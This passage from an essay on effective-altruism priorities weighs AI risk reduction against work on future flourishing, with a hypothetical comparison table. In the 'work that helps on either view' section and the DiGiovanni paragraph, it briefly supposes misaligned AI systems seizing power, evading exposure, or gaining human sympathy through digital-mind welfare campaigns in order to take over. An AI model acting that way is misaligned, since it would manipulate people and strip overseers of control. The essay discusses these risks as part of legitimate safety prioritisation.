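His rule is extremely demanding, because a single reasonable assignment is enough to prevent a ranking. On his ranges, an impartial altruist could not even say that it would be better to stop someone from deliberately ending human civilisation, since whatever came after might be better. Most people will take that as a sign that the ranges are too wide or the rule too strict. But the rule still allows people to intervene. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, notes that honesty, compassion and other values can guide people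 even when the total consequences are unknowable. Concern for people alive today could also guide them, and those people are much easier to think about than the inhabitants of distant galaxies.

Another, more modest response is to use the selection effect where it rests on something observable. Nobody can measure F among saved worlds, but a funder can find out whether careless companies would adopt a safety technique or only careful ones would. That would help the funder choose between two techniques without having to compare either with work on flourishing.

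### Work that helps on either view

Some projects both lower the risk and improve the future, so people can support them without settling the dispute. Bentham's Bulldog lists several in his summary of how to promote flourishing. Slowing the intelligence explosion would give developers more time to make systems safe and everyone else more time to decide what to do with them. Giving AI systems good values could make them less likely to seize power and better at helping people afterwards. Preventing AI-assisted coups would mostly protect the quality of the future, but the audits and limits on secret projects used to prevent them might also expose a misaligned system.

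A hypothetical comparison shows how little extra benefit such a project might need. One project only lowers the risk, by one percentage point in total. The other lowers it by half a percentage point in total but also raises the value of a surviving future by 0.1 percentage points in every state. The figures are based on the two-state example and are percentages of the value of the best feasible future.

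| | Saved worlds worth 1.9% | Saved worlds worth 12.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by one point | 0.019% | 0.12% |
| Lowers the risk by half a point and improves the future | 0.09% | 0.14% |

The mixed project does more good in both columns, slightly more if saved worlds are as good as average and almost five times as much if they are mostly badly run. This result depends on the improvement lasting, which is much harder to establish than a small fall in risk.

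People should still check that a project serves both aims. DiGiovanni notes that campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might help a misaligned AI win people's sympathy and take over. Slowing the leading companies might let a less careful government catch up. The best project for either aim alone is also unlikely to be the best for both, so someone who insists on serving both may achieve less than a specialist would.

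MacAskill's own priority is *viatopia*, his term for a state of society from which people could reach a near-best future without agreeing in advance on what it is. He thinks such a society would plausibly have very low existential risk, make room for many moral views, keep many futures open, and use careful methods for major decisions. Because low risk is part of the goal, people can work towards it together even if they disagree about how good the future would be if catastrophe were averted. They may still disagree about what to do first. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if existential risk is especially high in the next few years, people should reduce it first and then turn to flourishing. That works for decisions that can wait, but if a few governments and companies are about to settle who controls advanced AI, it may be too late to influence that decision by the time the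 risk has fallen.

For an individual, differences in skill may matter more than any of these ratios. MacAskill and Trammell want people to do both kinds of work and think personal fit will often decide who does which. Flourishing work suits people who are comfortable with unusual moral ideas and can move between theory and practical detail in a field with few established methods. Many people would do more good in the better-developed fields of risk reduction. Others could spend the next few years gaining skills or saving money, which may be especially useful for flourishing because large funders support less of it. Those skills and savings will be of little use, though, if AGI arrives and the important decisions are made before people can use them.
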